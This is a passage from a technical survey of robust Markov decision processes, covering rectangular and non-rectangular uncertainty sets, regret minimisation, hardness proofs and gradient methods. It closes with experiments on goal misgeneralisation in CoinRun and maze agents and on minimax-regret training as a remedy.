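Rectangularity lets robust planning run with about as much computation as ordinary planning. Kumar and colleagues found that when L1 or L2 distance defines the uncertainty set, a round of robust value iteration takes the same order of computation as a round of ordinary value iteration. Wang, Kumar and colleagues add that the planner needs to consider only the set's extreme points, the members that are not mixtures of others. An L1 set has finitely many of these, although it contains infinitely many transition models.

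Rectangularity also restores uniform optimality. If the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, or s-rectangular and convex, one policy has the best worst-case return from every start state and for every start-state distribution. An error in the start-state distribution is therefore harmless to a robust planner, as it is to an ordinary one, provided the policy can choose separately in every state.

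### The price of independence

Errors in different states are often not independent, and assuming that they are can make an agent refuse a good option. Suppose a trader's route passes two stalls. The first sells umbrellas and earns 1 if it rains, which has probability p. The second sells sunglasses and earns 1 if it stays dry. Without discounting, the route has an expected return of p + (1 − p) = 1 for every value of p.

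If nothing is known about p, a rectangular set lets the adversary choose the weather separately at each stall. The adversary makes the umbrella stall dry and the sunglasses stall wet, a combination that cannot occur, so the planner values the route at 0. If the trader can earn a safe 0.5 by staying at home, the robust planner will choose that. The trader then gets the guaranteed 0.5 but loses half the available return, whatever the weather.

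The loss depends on the size of the set. If the trader knows that p is between 0.4 and 0.6, the adversary can only lower each stall's expected income to 0.4. The planner then values the route at 0.8 and takes it. Once p can be more than 0.25 away from one half, the planner values the route below staying at home. On a longer route the underestimates add up, because the adversary chooses the worst p for every stall.

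A wrong discount factor is another shared error. It changes the risk of the episode ending by the same amount in every state, but a rectangular adversary can choose a different risk in each. If no reward is negative, this makes no difference, because the highest risk is always the worst case. It matters in the example from Samiei and colleagues, where going left pays 10 at once and going right pays 50 a step later and then −50. Going right is better for every fixed discount factor from 0.3 to 0.7. But a rectangular adversary uses 0.3 before the gain and 0.7 between the gain and the loss, which makes going right worth 50 × 0.3 − 50 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 4.5, so the robust planner goes left.

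### Why no weaker assumption will do

One might hope to drop independence and keep its benefits, but Grand-Clément's notes of November 2026 prove that this is impossible in general. For a convex uncertainty set that includes its own boundary, the notes establish these equivalences:

- The robust Bellman equation gives the best worst-case return for every reward, discount factor and start-state distribution if and only if the set is s-rectangular.
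- With at least two states and two actions, a uniformly optimal policy exists for every reward and discount factor if and only if the set is s-rectangular.
- If that policy must also be deterministic, the set has to be (s,a)-rectangular.

The proofs of the Bellman equation results rely on a property called simultaneous solvability. For any values we assign to the possible outcomes, a single member of the set must be the worst in every state. The robust Bellman equation requires this property because it minimises in each state separately. The two stalls lack it if both depend on the same p, because the worst p is 0 at one and 1 at the other.

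The stalls also show how uniform optimality fails. Suppose opening a stall costs 0.4, the trader visits only one, and p is completely unknown. If she knows she will be at the umbrella stall, she should keep it closed, because opening it could lose 0.4. If she is equally likely to be sent to either stall, she should open whichever one she is sent to, because her expected profit is then 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 whatever p is. The best action at the umbrella stall therefore depends on how likely she was to be sent there, so no policy is optimal for both start-state distributions.

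These theorems require good behaviour for every possible reward, so a particular problem may be easy without rectangularity. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, found that some non-rectangular sets also work if the reward does not depend on the next state. But they prove that a rectangular set would give the same worst-case returns as any of these sets, so using one does not make the planner less cautious.

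### Building the set from data

The usual uncertainty set contains every transition distribution within a certain distance of the observed frequencies. The distance can be an L1 or L2 error, the largest error in any single probability, or a measure from information theory such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The radius can be smaller for actions with more observations. Rarely tried actions then receive a larger penalty, which counteracts planners' tendency to choose policies that look good only because data on them are scarce.

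Statistics offers a principled way to choose the radius. With S states, A actions and n observations of each action in each state, a standard inequality shows that all the L1 errors are at most

ε = √( 2 ln[SA(2ˢ − 2)/δ] / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten states, two actions and δ = 0.05, this gives a radius of 0.16 for 1,000 observations and 0.005 for a million. A radius of 0.16 is large. At γ = 0.99, the penalty per step exceeds 1, the highest possible reward in one step, as soon as the values of the best and worst states differ by more than about 13 out of a possible 100.

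If the uncertainty set contains the true dynamics with probability 95%, the robust policy achieves at least its worst-case return over the set with probability 95% or more. The policy can also achieve this return when the true dynamics lie outside the set, so requiring the set to contain every true probability is stricter than necessary. Engineers could instead tune the set's radius on held-out data, as Jiang and colleagues did with the discount factor, but they would then lose the statistical guarantee.

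If the true dynamics lie outside the set, the robust policy can return less than its guaranteed value, but the shortfall is at most the simulation lemma's bound for the L1 error between the true dynamics and the nearest member of the set. The engineers in the machine example assumed that running gently never breaks the machine. If it does so 1% of the time, the robust policy returns 91.7 instead of the guaranteed 100. This shortfall of 8.3 is within the bound, which is 9.9 when scaled for rewards of up to 11. A robust planner gives no more protection than any other planner against errors that its designers left out of the set.

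This makes it risky to exclude transitions just because nobody has seen them. Kumar and colleagues let designers forbid the adversary from using transitions with an estimated probability of zero, so that a robot on a grid cannot jump across it. The restriction makes sense when the transition is physically impossible. In the machine example, it would exclude breakdowns because none had occurred in 13 steps, and the robust planner would run the machine hard.

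Whether the errors are independent also depends on their source. If engineers estimate each probability from separate observations, the sampling errors are independent, although they are unlikely to all be at their worst together. But if a simulator has the wrong friction value, the errors in every transition that involves contact are related, and a rectangular set describes them badly.

### Minimising regret instead

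Worst-case return has another drawback. The worst environments in the set may be bad for every policy, and a planner that concentrates on them learns little about which policy to choose. An alternative is to minimise worst-case regret,

max over P in 𝒫 of [ return of the best policy under P − return of π under P ].

Minimising worst-case regret changes the trader's decision even with a rectangular set. Staying at home has a worst-case regret of 1.5, because both stalls might have succeeded and earned 2. Taking the route has a worst-case regret of 0.5. The best policy under this criterion takes the route with probability 0.75, which lowers the worst-case regret to 0.375. When both stalls depend on the same weather, this policy earns 0.875 on average, compared with 0.5 for the policy that maximises worst-case return.

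However, rectangular sets lose their computational advantage when the objective is regret. Engelen, Junges and colleagues proved in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (August 2026) that finding a policy with minimal worst-case regret is NP-hard even for (s,a)-rectangular sets. They also proved that checking whether a given policy's worst-case regret is below a threshold is at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Ghavamzadeh, Petrik and Chow had stated this second result in 2016, but their proof covered only a restricted class of policies.

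The problem is harder because the adversary now has two aims, to make the agent's policy do badly and to make some other policy do well, and both policies may use the same uncertain transition. The worst choice for one policy may then not maximise the gap between their returns. In an example from Engelen and colleagues, two policies depend on one unknown probability x, and their returns differ by x(1 − x)/(4 − x). The gap is zero at x = 0 and at x = 1 but reaches about 0.07 near x = 0.54. Checking only the extreme points is enough to find the worst-case return, but it would miss this maximum gap. Comparing two policies is easy again when they share no uncertain transitions.

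Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, these results rule out an efficient exact method that works in every case. Approximations are still possible, including training methods that search for environments with high regret. Engelen and colleagues propose preparing several policies in advance and choosing among them as evidence arrives. Their example is an actuator with an unknown amount of slip between 0 and 1. Its probability of success is 1 minus the squared difference between the slip and its calibration. The best single calibration, 0.5, has a worst-case regret of 1/4. With three calibrations, the worst-case regret is 1/16, and with five it is 1/64. These figures assume that the agent always uses the best calibration it has, so they exclude any losses while it finds out which one is best.

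## Robust optimisation with errors shared between states

If a robot simulator has the wrong friction coefficient, a rectangular uncertainty set lets the adversary make the floor slippery in one state and rough in the next. Designers can instead use a set in which one coefficient determines the transition probabilities of every state.

*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) describes two other common sources of shared errors. A statistical confidence region for a whole transition model limits the total error, so a larger error in one state leaves less room for errors elsewhere. In medicine, a patient's genes and background influence many transitions at once.

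The robust Bellman equation still has a solution for such a set. But the equation minimises separately in each state, so its solution is the worst case over the smallest rectangular set that contains the real set. This guarantee is valid but can be much too low. It was 0 for the trader whose route passes an umbrella stall and a sunglasses stall, although the route earns 1 in any weather.

### Start states matter again

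With a convex rectangular uncertainty set, one policy is best for every start-state distribution. Shared errors remove this property, so a wrong start-state distribution can again lead a perfect planner to choose a suboptimal policy.

The trader from the earlier example visits only one stall, pays 0.4 to open it and does not know the chance of rain, p. She is sent to the umbrella stall with probability q. If she always opens, her expected profit is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) − 0.4. The worst p is 0 or 1, so her guaranteed expected profit is the smaller of q and 1 − q, minus 0.4. When q is 0.5, this is 0.1, and no other policy guarantees more.

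When q is below 0.5, she should still always open the umbrella stall, but open the sunglasses stall only with probability q/(1 − q). Her risks from rain and from dry weather then balance, and she earns 0.2q on average for every p:

| True q | Guarantee of the policy planned for q = 0.5 | Best possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.02 |
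| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

A planner who wrongly believes that q is 0.5 may therefore lose money, even though she knows the reward and the range of p and calculates correctly. The right policy would have been certain to make a profit on average.

Grand-Clément proves that, even for a general uncertainty set, one policy is best for every start state, provided the start state is known in advance. For the trader, this policy keeps both stalls closed. It earns nothing when q is 0.5, although another policy would guarantee her 0.1. Uncertainty about the start state helps her because bad weather for one stall is good weather for the other.

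### Learning which environment is real

If the environment is fixed, an agent with memory can learn which environment in the set it is in. In Grand-Clément's version of the permanently closed bridge, with γ = 0.9, a policy that learns which bridge is open from its first delivery earns only 0.45 less than one given this information from the start.

Only one state is uncertain in that example, and learning helps only because the set is not convex. When states share an error, learning can help even if the set is convex.

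Another of Grand-Clément's examples can be restated as a bet on the weather. Each day is wet or dry, and the next day is wet with unknown probability p, whatever today's weather. Every day the agent bets on whether the weather will change. The reward is −1 for a wrong bet, 0 for a correct bet on no change, and 1 for a correct bet on a change.

The best policy without memory is to bet on no change two-thirds of the time. It loses 1/3 a day on average for every p, or 3.33 in total at γ = 0.9. The robust Bellman equation gives the same figure. Under Grand-Clément's alternative policy, the agent bets this way for two days, notes the weather on the second, and bets on that same weather every day from then on. One day's weather is weak evidence about p, but the worst-case loss falls to 2.66. Given unlimited time, the agent could estimate p exactly. Its average daily loss would then be at most 1/9,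 with the maximum at p = 1/3 and p = 2/3.

Wang and Si prove a theorem about agents that maximise their long-run average reward. If a learning policy's regret per step shrinks to zero in every environment in the set, no policy has a better worst-case average, and this worst-case average is as high as if the agent had known its environment from the start. The theorem does not require rectangularity.

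Such a policy may not exist if mistakes are permanent. In Wang and Si's counterexample, one action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever and the other to a state that gives 0 forever, and the agent does not know which is which. No policy can guarantee an average reward above 0.5, because the agent cannot go back and choose again once it learns the answer. Similarly, a delivery robot that wrecks itself on its first crossing cannot use what it learned there. Wang and Si show that learning is possible if the agent can always get back to every state that matters in the long run.

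A long-run average also doesn't reflect the reward lost during learning, because any finite loss eventually becomes negligible. For typical learning algorithms, the guaranteed limit on the total shortfall can grow with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and Si instead have the agent follow the best policy for the worst environment while running a statistical test. If the data are inconsistent with that environment, the agent switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the current stage. The total shortfall from the guaranteed average then stays below a fixed limit, however long the agent runs.

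### Why the exact problem is hard

For a general uncertainty set, even calculating the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors, which uses a map of n towns connected by one-way roads. The agent makes no choices and earns 1 whenever it is in its home town. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of entering any one town must also add up to 1. This constraint makes the adversary's choices in different towns depend on each other and implies that the agent returns home after n steps or fewer on average.

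The return cannot be lower than 1/(1 − γⁿ), its value when visits are exactly n steps apart. The adversary can achieve this only if some round trip visits every town once. Calculating the worst case would therefore determine whether such a trip exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

A policy is easy to evaluate when the set contains only two models, because a planner can calculate its return under each and take the lower one. Li (2025) proves in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best memoryless policy is still NP-hard. In Li's first construction, the agent goes through a series of rounds, each with its own cost. The agent incurs that cost under one model if it chooses left and under the other if it chooses right. The worst-case total is half the sum of all costs only if the costs can be divided into two groups with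 equal sums, and deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided this way is NP-hard.

An agent could avoid this calculation by tossing a coin in every round, for an expected cost of half the sum under either model. Li's second construction therefore adds another choice to each round so that random policies incur an extra cost.

These proofs depend on the agent having no memory. In the second construction, the first move reveals which model is true, so an agent that remembers the result can avoid every later cost. Its worst-case expected cost is half the cost of the first round. Li excludes policies with memory because the memory they need can grow exponentially with the number of steps, but one bit is enough here.

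Approximate solutions can be equally hard to find. In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) study memoryless policies and finite lists of transition models. When each step costs between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the total cost lies between 0 and 10, and they prove that finding a policy within 3.6 of the best worst-case cost is NP-hard.

They also prove that when transition errors are independent, it can be NP-hard to decide whether any policy lets a robot keep several kinds of cost below a limit in the worst case.

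### Gradient methods that get stuck

Policy gradient methods seemed to avoid the failure of dynamic programming, but they are not guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for every closed and bounded uncertainty set. At each step, the algorithm finds the worst model for the current policy and adjusts the policy to do better under that model. Kitamura and colleagues show that this guarantee does not hold, correcting several papers that claimed it did, including an earlier one led by Kitamura.

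Li had already published a counterexample in 2025, which we can restate as a choice between two jobs. The agent picks job A or job B, sees a coloured lamp, and presses a left or right button. In job A, pressing left gives a reward of −1 and pressing right gives 0. In job B, pressing left gives 1 and pressing right gives −1. The lamp's colour depends on the job, but the agent doesn't know which colour stands for which job, and its choice of button can depend only on the colour.

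The best policy always picks job B and presses left, which earns 1. Suppose training starts from a policy that always picks job A and presses right, which earns 0. If the agent picks job B slightly more often, it loses reward because it still presses right. If it knew the colour code, it could first learn to press left when it sees job B's colour, and picking job B more often would then raise its return. Without the code, pressing left at either colour lowers the return under the model in which that colour means job A. The worst-case return has to fall to −1/3 before it can rise to 1, so an algorithm that makes only small improvements never leaves the starting policy.

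Kitamura and colleagues give a counterexample with three states, two actions and two models. Training that begins at a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 stays close to it, although another policy has one of only 0.1. Every state has some chance of being a start state, which in an ordinary MDP would prevent training from getting stuck like this.

They also prove that gradient methods do work if every policy has a single worst transition model, or if one of the worst models for each policy gives every action in every state at least as high a cost as the others do. All (s,a)-rectangular sets meet the second condition. The number of updates in their proof grows with 1/ε⁴ for an error of ε, compared with 1/ε in an ordinary MDP, and also grows as the least likely start state becomes rarer.

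Li shows that the condition that each policy has a single worst model is of little use for a finite list of models. If one policy changes gradually into another with a different worst model, two models must give the same lowest return at some point on the way. So if every policy has a unique worst model, it must be the same model for all of them, and the problem is an ordinary MDP. Kitamura and colleagues note that designers can make the worst model in a convex set unique by penalising the adversary for moving away from the estimated probabilities. This also works for shared errors, but it changes what the agent optimises. Nobody has yet proved that gradient methods succeed on all s-rectangular sets, although dynamic programming handles these sets well.

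### Limited forms of dependence

Researchers have proposed several uncertainty sets that allow some dependence between states and still permit efficient planning.

One approach limits how often the transition probabilities can deviate from the designers' estimate. Suppose each of a route's ten legs normally earns 1 but earns 0 in the worst case. A rectangular adversary can impose the worst case on every leg, which reduces the total to 0. If the adversary can do this on at most two legs, the total is at least 8. Grand-Clément solves this "lightning does not strike twice" model by adding the number of past deviations to the state, so that dynamic programming works again. The model suits rare, isolated faults but not a wrong friction coefficient, which causes a deviation at every contact.

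A more general version, k-rectangularity, applies to tasks with a fixed number of steps in which the agent visits each state at most once. Observing the transition probabilities in some states can narrow the range of probabilities possible in the others. An uncertainty set is k-rectangular if these observations can leave at most k different ranges for the remaining states. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because observations in one state don't narrow the range in another, and a limit of two deviations gives k = 3. The planner adds the current range to the state, so the problem grows by a factor of at most k.

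If the trader's two stalls share an unknown p that can take any value from 0 to 1, no finite k is large enough, because each value observed at one stall leaves only one possible value at the other, and that value is different each time. If p can take only five values, k is 6. This model and the limit on deviations require the agent to observe the transition probabilities or deviations themselves. Seeing rain once does not tell the trader what p is, so she could not carry out the plan. Grand-Clément considers this requirement an important limitation.

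The factor-matrix model has r unknown probability distributions over next states, called factors. Each state and action uses a known mixture of them:

P(s, a, s′) = Σ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ(s′), summed over the factors i = 1 to r,

where the weights u are fixed and the adversary chooses the factors w. The set is r-rectangular if the adversary can choose each factor independently of the others. Goh and coauthors used the factor-matrix model in 2014 to describe how patients' health changes, and showed how to evaluate a fixed policy under certain assumptions. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, added an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy on r-rectangular sets, and proved that some deterministic policy is always optimal.

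Their rewards depend only on the current state and action, and this restriction is essential. In his notes of November 2026, Grand-Clément proves that if rewards can also depend on the next state, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor. His proof uses a group of people, some of whom know each other. At each step, the process draws a person at random, always with the same unknown probabilities. The reward is 0 if this person and the previous one know each other, and 1 otherwise, including when the same person is drawn twice in a row.

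The adversary does best by dividing the probability equally among the largest circle of people who all know each other. If the circle has ω members, reward comes only from drawing the same person twice, which happens with probability 1/ω. Calculating the worst-case return would therefore give the size of the largest circle, which is NP-hard to find. The bet on the weather is also a single-factor problem with rewards of this kind, so the best policy for an r-rectangular set may need memory too.

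If rewards do not depend on the next state, the same next states are bad from every current state, so the adversary can choose one version of each factor that is worst for every current state. Grand-Clément shows this by treating the factors as extra states. The process first selects a factor with known probabilities, and that factor then determines the next state. The errors in this enlarged process are independent, so ordinary robust planning applies.

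Goyal and Grand-Clément found in two numerical examples that policies computed for an r-rectangular set did better than policies for an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and under the estimated probabilities. But Grand-Clément and colleagues later proved that an r-rectangular set gives every policy the same worst-case return as the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Any reduction in caution must therefore come from narrower ranges for individual probabilities, not from the link between states.

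A friction coefficient generally fits none of these models. It affects different movements in different ways, so each movement would need its own factor, but all the factors would depend on that one coefficient. Goyal and Grand-Clement prove that any uncertainty set can take the factor form if the factors may depend on each other, but then the problem is as hard as before. A practical alternative is to plan for a few friction values and have the robot estimate which is closest to the real one. This is similar to the policy portfolios of Engelen and colleagues.

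### Uncertain start states and discount factors

We can treat errors in the start-state distribution and the discount factor in the same way, using the enlarged process with a dummy first state and an end state.

An uncertain start-state distribution affects only the transitions out of the dummy state, so it is independent of every other error. If the rest of the uncertainty set is convex and rectangular, the whole set can be too. The adversary chooses the start-state distribution with the lowest average value, which changes the guarantee but not the best policy. Suppose the robust value is 100 from easy starts and 40 from hard ones. If hard starts make up between 10% and 30% of episodes, the guarantee is 82, and the best policy is the same as if the share were known to be 10%.

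When other errors are shared, uncertainty about start states can change the policy. If the trader knows only that q is between 0.45 and 0.55, she should always open and can count on a profit of at least 0.05. If q may be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, no policy guarantees a profit, and she should keep both stalls closed.

An uncertain discount factor is a shared error, but it is easy to handle if no reward is negative, because the lowest possible γ is then always the worst case and the planner can use that value. If no reward is positive, the worst case is always the highest possible γ.

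The calculation is easy in these cases, but the resulting policy can be very short-sighted. In Denis's example, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.01 per step or walk to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step. Suppose the walk takes 100 steps and γ is between 0.95 and 0.99. The robust planner uses 0.95, so it stays, because staying is worth 0.20 and walking 0.12. If the true value is 0.99, staying is worth 1 and walking 36.6, so the planner has given up 35.6 to avoid a possible loss of 0.08. Minimising worst-case regret would favour the walk.

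If rewards have mixed signs, the worst discount factor depends on the policy and may lie inside the range. Suppose one option pays 12 immediately, and another pays 20, then −40, then 40, which is worth 20 − 40γ + 40γ². The second option is worth 16.4 at both γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, so a planner that checks only the ends of this range chooses it. At γ = 0.5, however, it is worth only 10, less than the first option. For a given memoryless policy, the planner can search the range for the worst γ, because only one number varies. The hardness proofs for general sets do not show how hard it is to find the best policy when only γ is uncertain.

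If γ is the chance of continuing after each step, an agent can also learn about it by surviving. A robot has about a 90% chance of still running after 10 steps if γ is 0.99, but only a 0.1% chance if γ is 0.5. The best policy may therefore depend on how long the robot has been running. If γ stands for people's preferences instead, survival provides no evidence about it.

### Environments outside every set

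All these guarantees assume that the real environment belongs to the uncertainty set. Learning does not remove this assumption, and the real world is usually more complicated than any model an agent can store. For example, an agent that estimates a fixed chance of rain may make mistakes if the weather depends on the season, because no single probability describes it.

Infra-Bayesian decision theory, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, addresses this problem with deliberately incomplete hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, rather than the single distribution of an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, so it can describe some features of the environment and leave the rest open. For example, the trader could consider the hypothesis that it rains every Monday, with no assumption about other days. This can be true however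 complicated the weather is on those days. She would evaluate each policy by its worst case under the hypothesis.

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy prove bounds on the regret of agents that learn which of these hypotheses is true. At each step, the environment may follow any distribution that the true hypothesis allows, and which one it follows may depend on everything that has happened so far. They measure regret against the best return that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. The trader therefore has to learn to open the umbrella stall on Mondays, but she does not have to find patterns in the weather on other days.

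Their results cover a robust form of reinforcement learning with finitely many states. They do not address computing time, so an agent may learn from few observations and still need an impractical amount of calculation. The guarantee also requires at least one of the agent's hypotheses to be true. Designers can always meet this requirement by adding a hypothesis that allows every possible environment, but that hypothesis guarantees nothing better than the worst outcome that any environment could produce.

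## Experiments on training levels and start states

The theorems on start states do not determine what a trained agent will do in situations absent from training. Games and mazes are well suited to testing this because researchers can move one object without changing the reward. A level is one fully specified version of such a game, with its own layout, rules of movement and starting position. The layout is part of the start state, so we can treat training on unrepresentative levels as training on the wrong start states.

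### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game to test how well agents cope with new layouts. A character starts at the far left and has to get past deadly obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues used the game to test an agent's goal instead of its skill. They trained a neural network for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ran past the coin. The reward was correct throughout, at 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else, but in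 training the agent earned the same reward whether it pursued the coin or just ran to the right.

How often such an agent gets the coin is a poor measure of its goal, because the coin often lies in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a rerun in which a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

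The agent might also have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, rather than just running to the right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So the critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

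Agents in mazes also learned substitute goals. One agent trained to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures at the top of the screen of the keys it held.

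Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. They count a low test reward as goal misgeneralisation only if the path is more probable for an agent pursuing some goal than for a randomly drawn fixed rule of reaction. They tested the method on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old position and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered. The method needs a list of possible goals and soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

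### How much variety is enough

Moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun, and moving it more often helped further. At 2%, levels with a moved coin were 50 times as common in testing as in training, a large but finite mismatch. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) instead varied the coin's distance from the end. Spreading coins evenly over the last 20% of the level taught the agent to collect them anywhere.

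Neither figure is a general rule. Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in one corner of a maze, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Designers also need to know what to vary, and they may not anticipate the goal the agent will learn.

### Levels that distinguish two goals

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked whether a training method could find the informative levels without anyone specifying what to look for. In their main example, the true goal is for a mouse in a maze to reach a piece of cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so reaching that corner is a proxy goal.

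A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. For example, if the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the cheese is also the shortest route to the corner, so no reward in that level can discourage a mouse from seeking the corner.

A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than C below the best possible. For example, if the cheese is not in the corner, a mouse can go to the corner, stay there and earn 0 when it could have earned about 1. The definition requires only one such policy, because another corner-seeking mouse might pass the cheese on its way.

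Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Alignment failures are most likely when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### Why a high average permits the wrong goal

Standard training maximises the average return over the training levels, but in practice it reaches only a nearly optimal policy. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that if α is at most ε, some acceptable policy is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but loses more than βC of the true return there.

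To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues construct a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. But in deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels. With α = 1%, ε = 0.01, β = 90% and C = 0.5, the policy loses on average at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment.

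The theorem shows that the wrong goal is possible but not that it is likely, because a policy that seeks the cheese is also acceptable.

Under Theorem 2, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible has an average return within ε of the best possible in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there. If a mouse seeks the corner, an adversary that maximises regret would choose only levels with the cheese elsewhere, however rare those levels are in the ordinary training mix.

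The proof relies on the policy being able to see which level it is in. It can then choose the best behaviour for each level separately, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy with worst-case regret of at most ε loses at most ε in any level, and therefore in any mix of levels. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best in every possible mix must have a worst-case regret of at most ε. Minimising regret is NP-hard in robust MDPs, where the agent does not know which model is true. Here a planner could in principle solve the levels one at a time, but in practice there are far too many of them.

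### Why worst-case return is not enough

Maximising the worst-case return, as in robust MDPs, does not give the same protection if there are levels in which nobody can score. Suppose that the cheese is in the corner in 89% of training levels, elsewhere in 1%, and walled in so that the mouse cannot reach it in 10%. Without discounting, three simple policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Cheese in corner | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese walled in | Average return | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
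|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 1 |
| stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three policies have the same worst-case return, because even the best mouse gets zero return when the cheese is walled in. Every policy therefore has zero regret on that level, and the right policy alone has the lowest worst-case regret. It also has the highest average return, but by only 0.01.

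Removing the impossible levels would not solve the problem. If the best possible return in the hardest remaining level is 0.1, any policy that earns 0.1 in every level has the highest possible worst-case return, even if most levels allow a return of 1.

### Three mazes and three ways to train

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in mazes on a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the usual training levels have the cheese in the top-left corner, and the distinguishing ones have it anywhere.
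- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish. In distinguishing levels the two are apart, and reaching either one ends the episode.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The usual levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

The experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels. The level labels are approximate, especially in Keys and Chests, where the best order of collection depends on the layout.

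Domain randomisation, the standard method, draws training levels from the fixed mix and maximises average return. The other two methods approximate the adversary of Theorem 2. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues proposed this approach to training in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). Prioritised level replay samples new levels from the mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps the levels with the highest regret in a store of 4,096 for training. It can therefore train on a rare level many times, but only after sampling it once. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) studies a related approach outside reinforcement learning, where the test data are a reweighting of the training data. Reweighting also cannot add cases that never occur in training.

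The level-editing method, ACCEL, also makes a dozen small random changes to levels that the agent has just trained on, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse. It stores the edited levels if their regret is high. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese or the dish or changed the number of keys or chests, so they could create more distinguishing levels only from existing ones.

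Both methods need an estimate of regret, which requires estimating the best possible return in a level. The practical estimator takes the highest return the agent has achieved in that level and subtracts the agent's current average return. The other estimator calculates the best return exactly, using a shortest-path calculation in the cheese mazes and a comparison of 21,600 possible collection orders in Keys and Chests. Such exact calculations are rarely available outside simple games.

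### How many distinguishing levels each method needed

With domain randomisation, about 10% of training levels had to be distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. With fewer, agents did well in ordinary levels but badly in distinguishing ones, where they still competently reached the corner or the dish, or piled up keys.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method was robust at a share of 1%, and some were robust at lower shares. Level editing with exact regret was robust in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. Replay with the practical estimator was the least robust regret-based method overall. When tested with the cheese in each possible position, even the better agents failed in some positions.

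Regret-based training took almost twice as long on the same hardware, because the agent also has to play levels just to estimate its regret. But domain randomisation did not catch up when trained for longer. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, its agents did gradually stop going for the dish after 200 million steps, but with still fewer distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps did not bring them to the performance that most regret-based methods had reached within 200 million.

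If the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, neither replay nor restricted editing could introduce them. In a further experiment, the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese freely or changed the numbers of keys and chests. Level editing could then prevent misgeneralisation even when the initial mix contained no distinguishing levels.

They also trained agents against an adversary that looked for levels with low return instead of high regret. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels in the adversary's store were unsolvable for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents were simply incompetent and failed even in ordinary levels, probably because they almost never received a reward to learn from.

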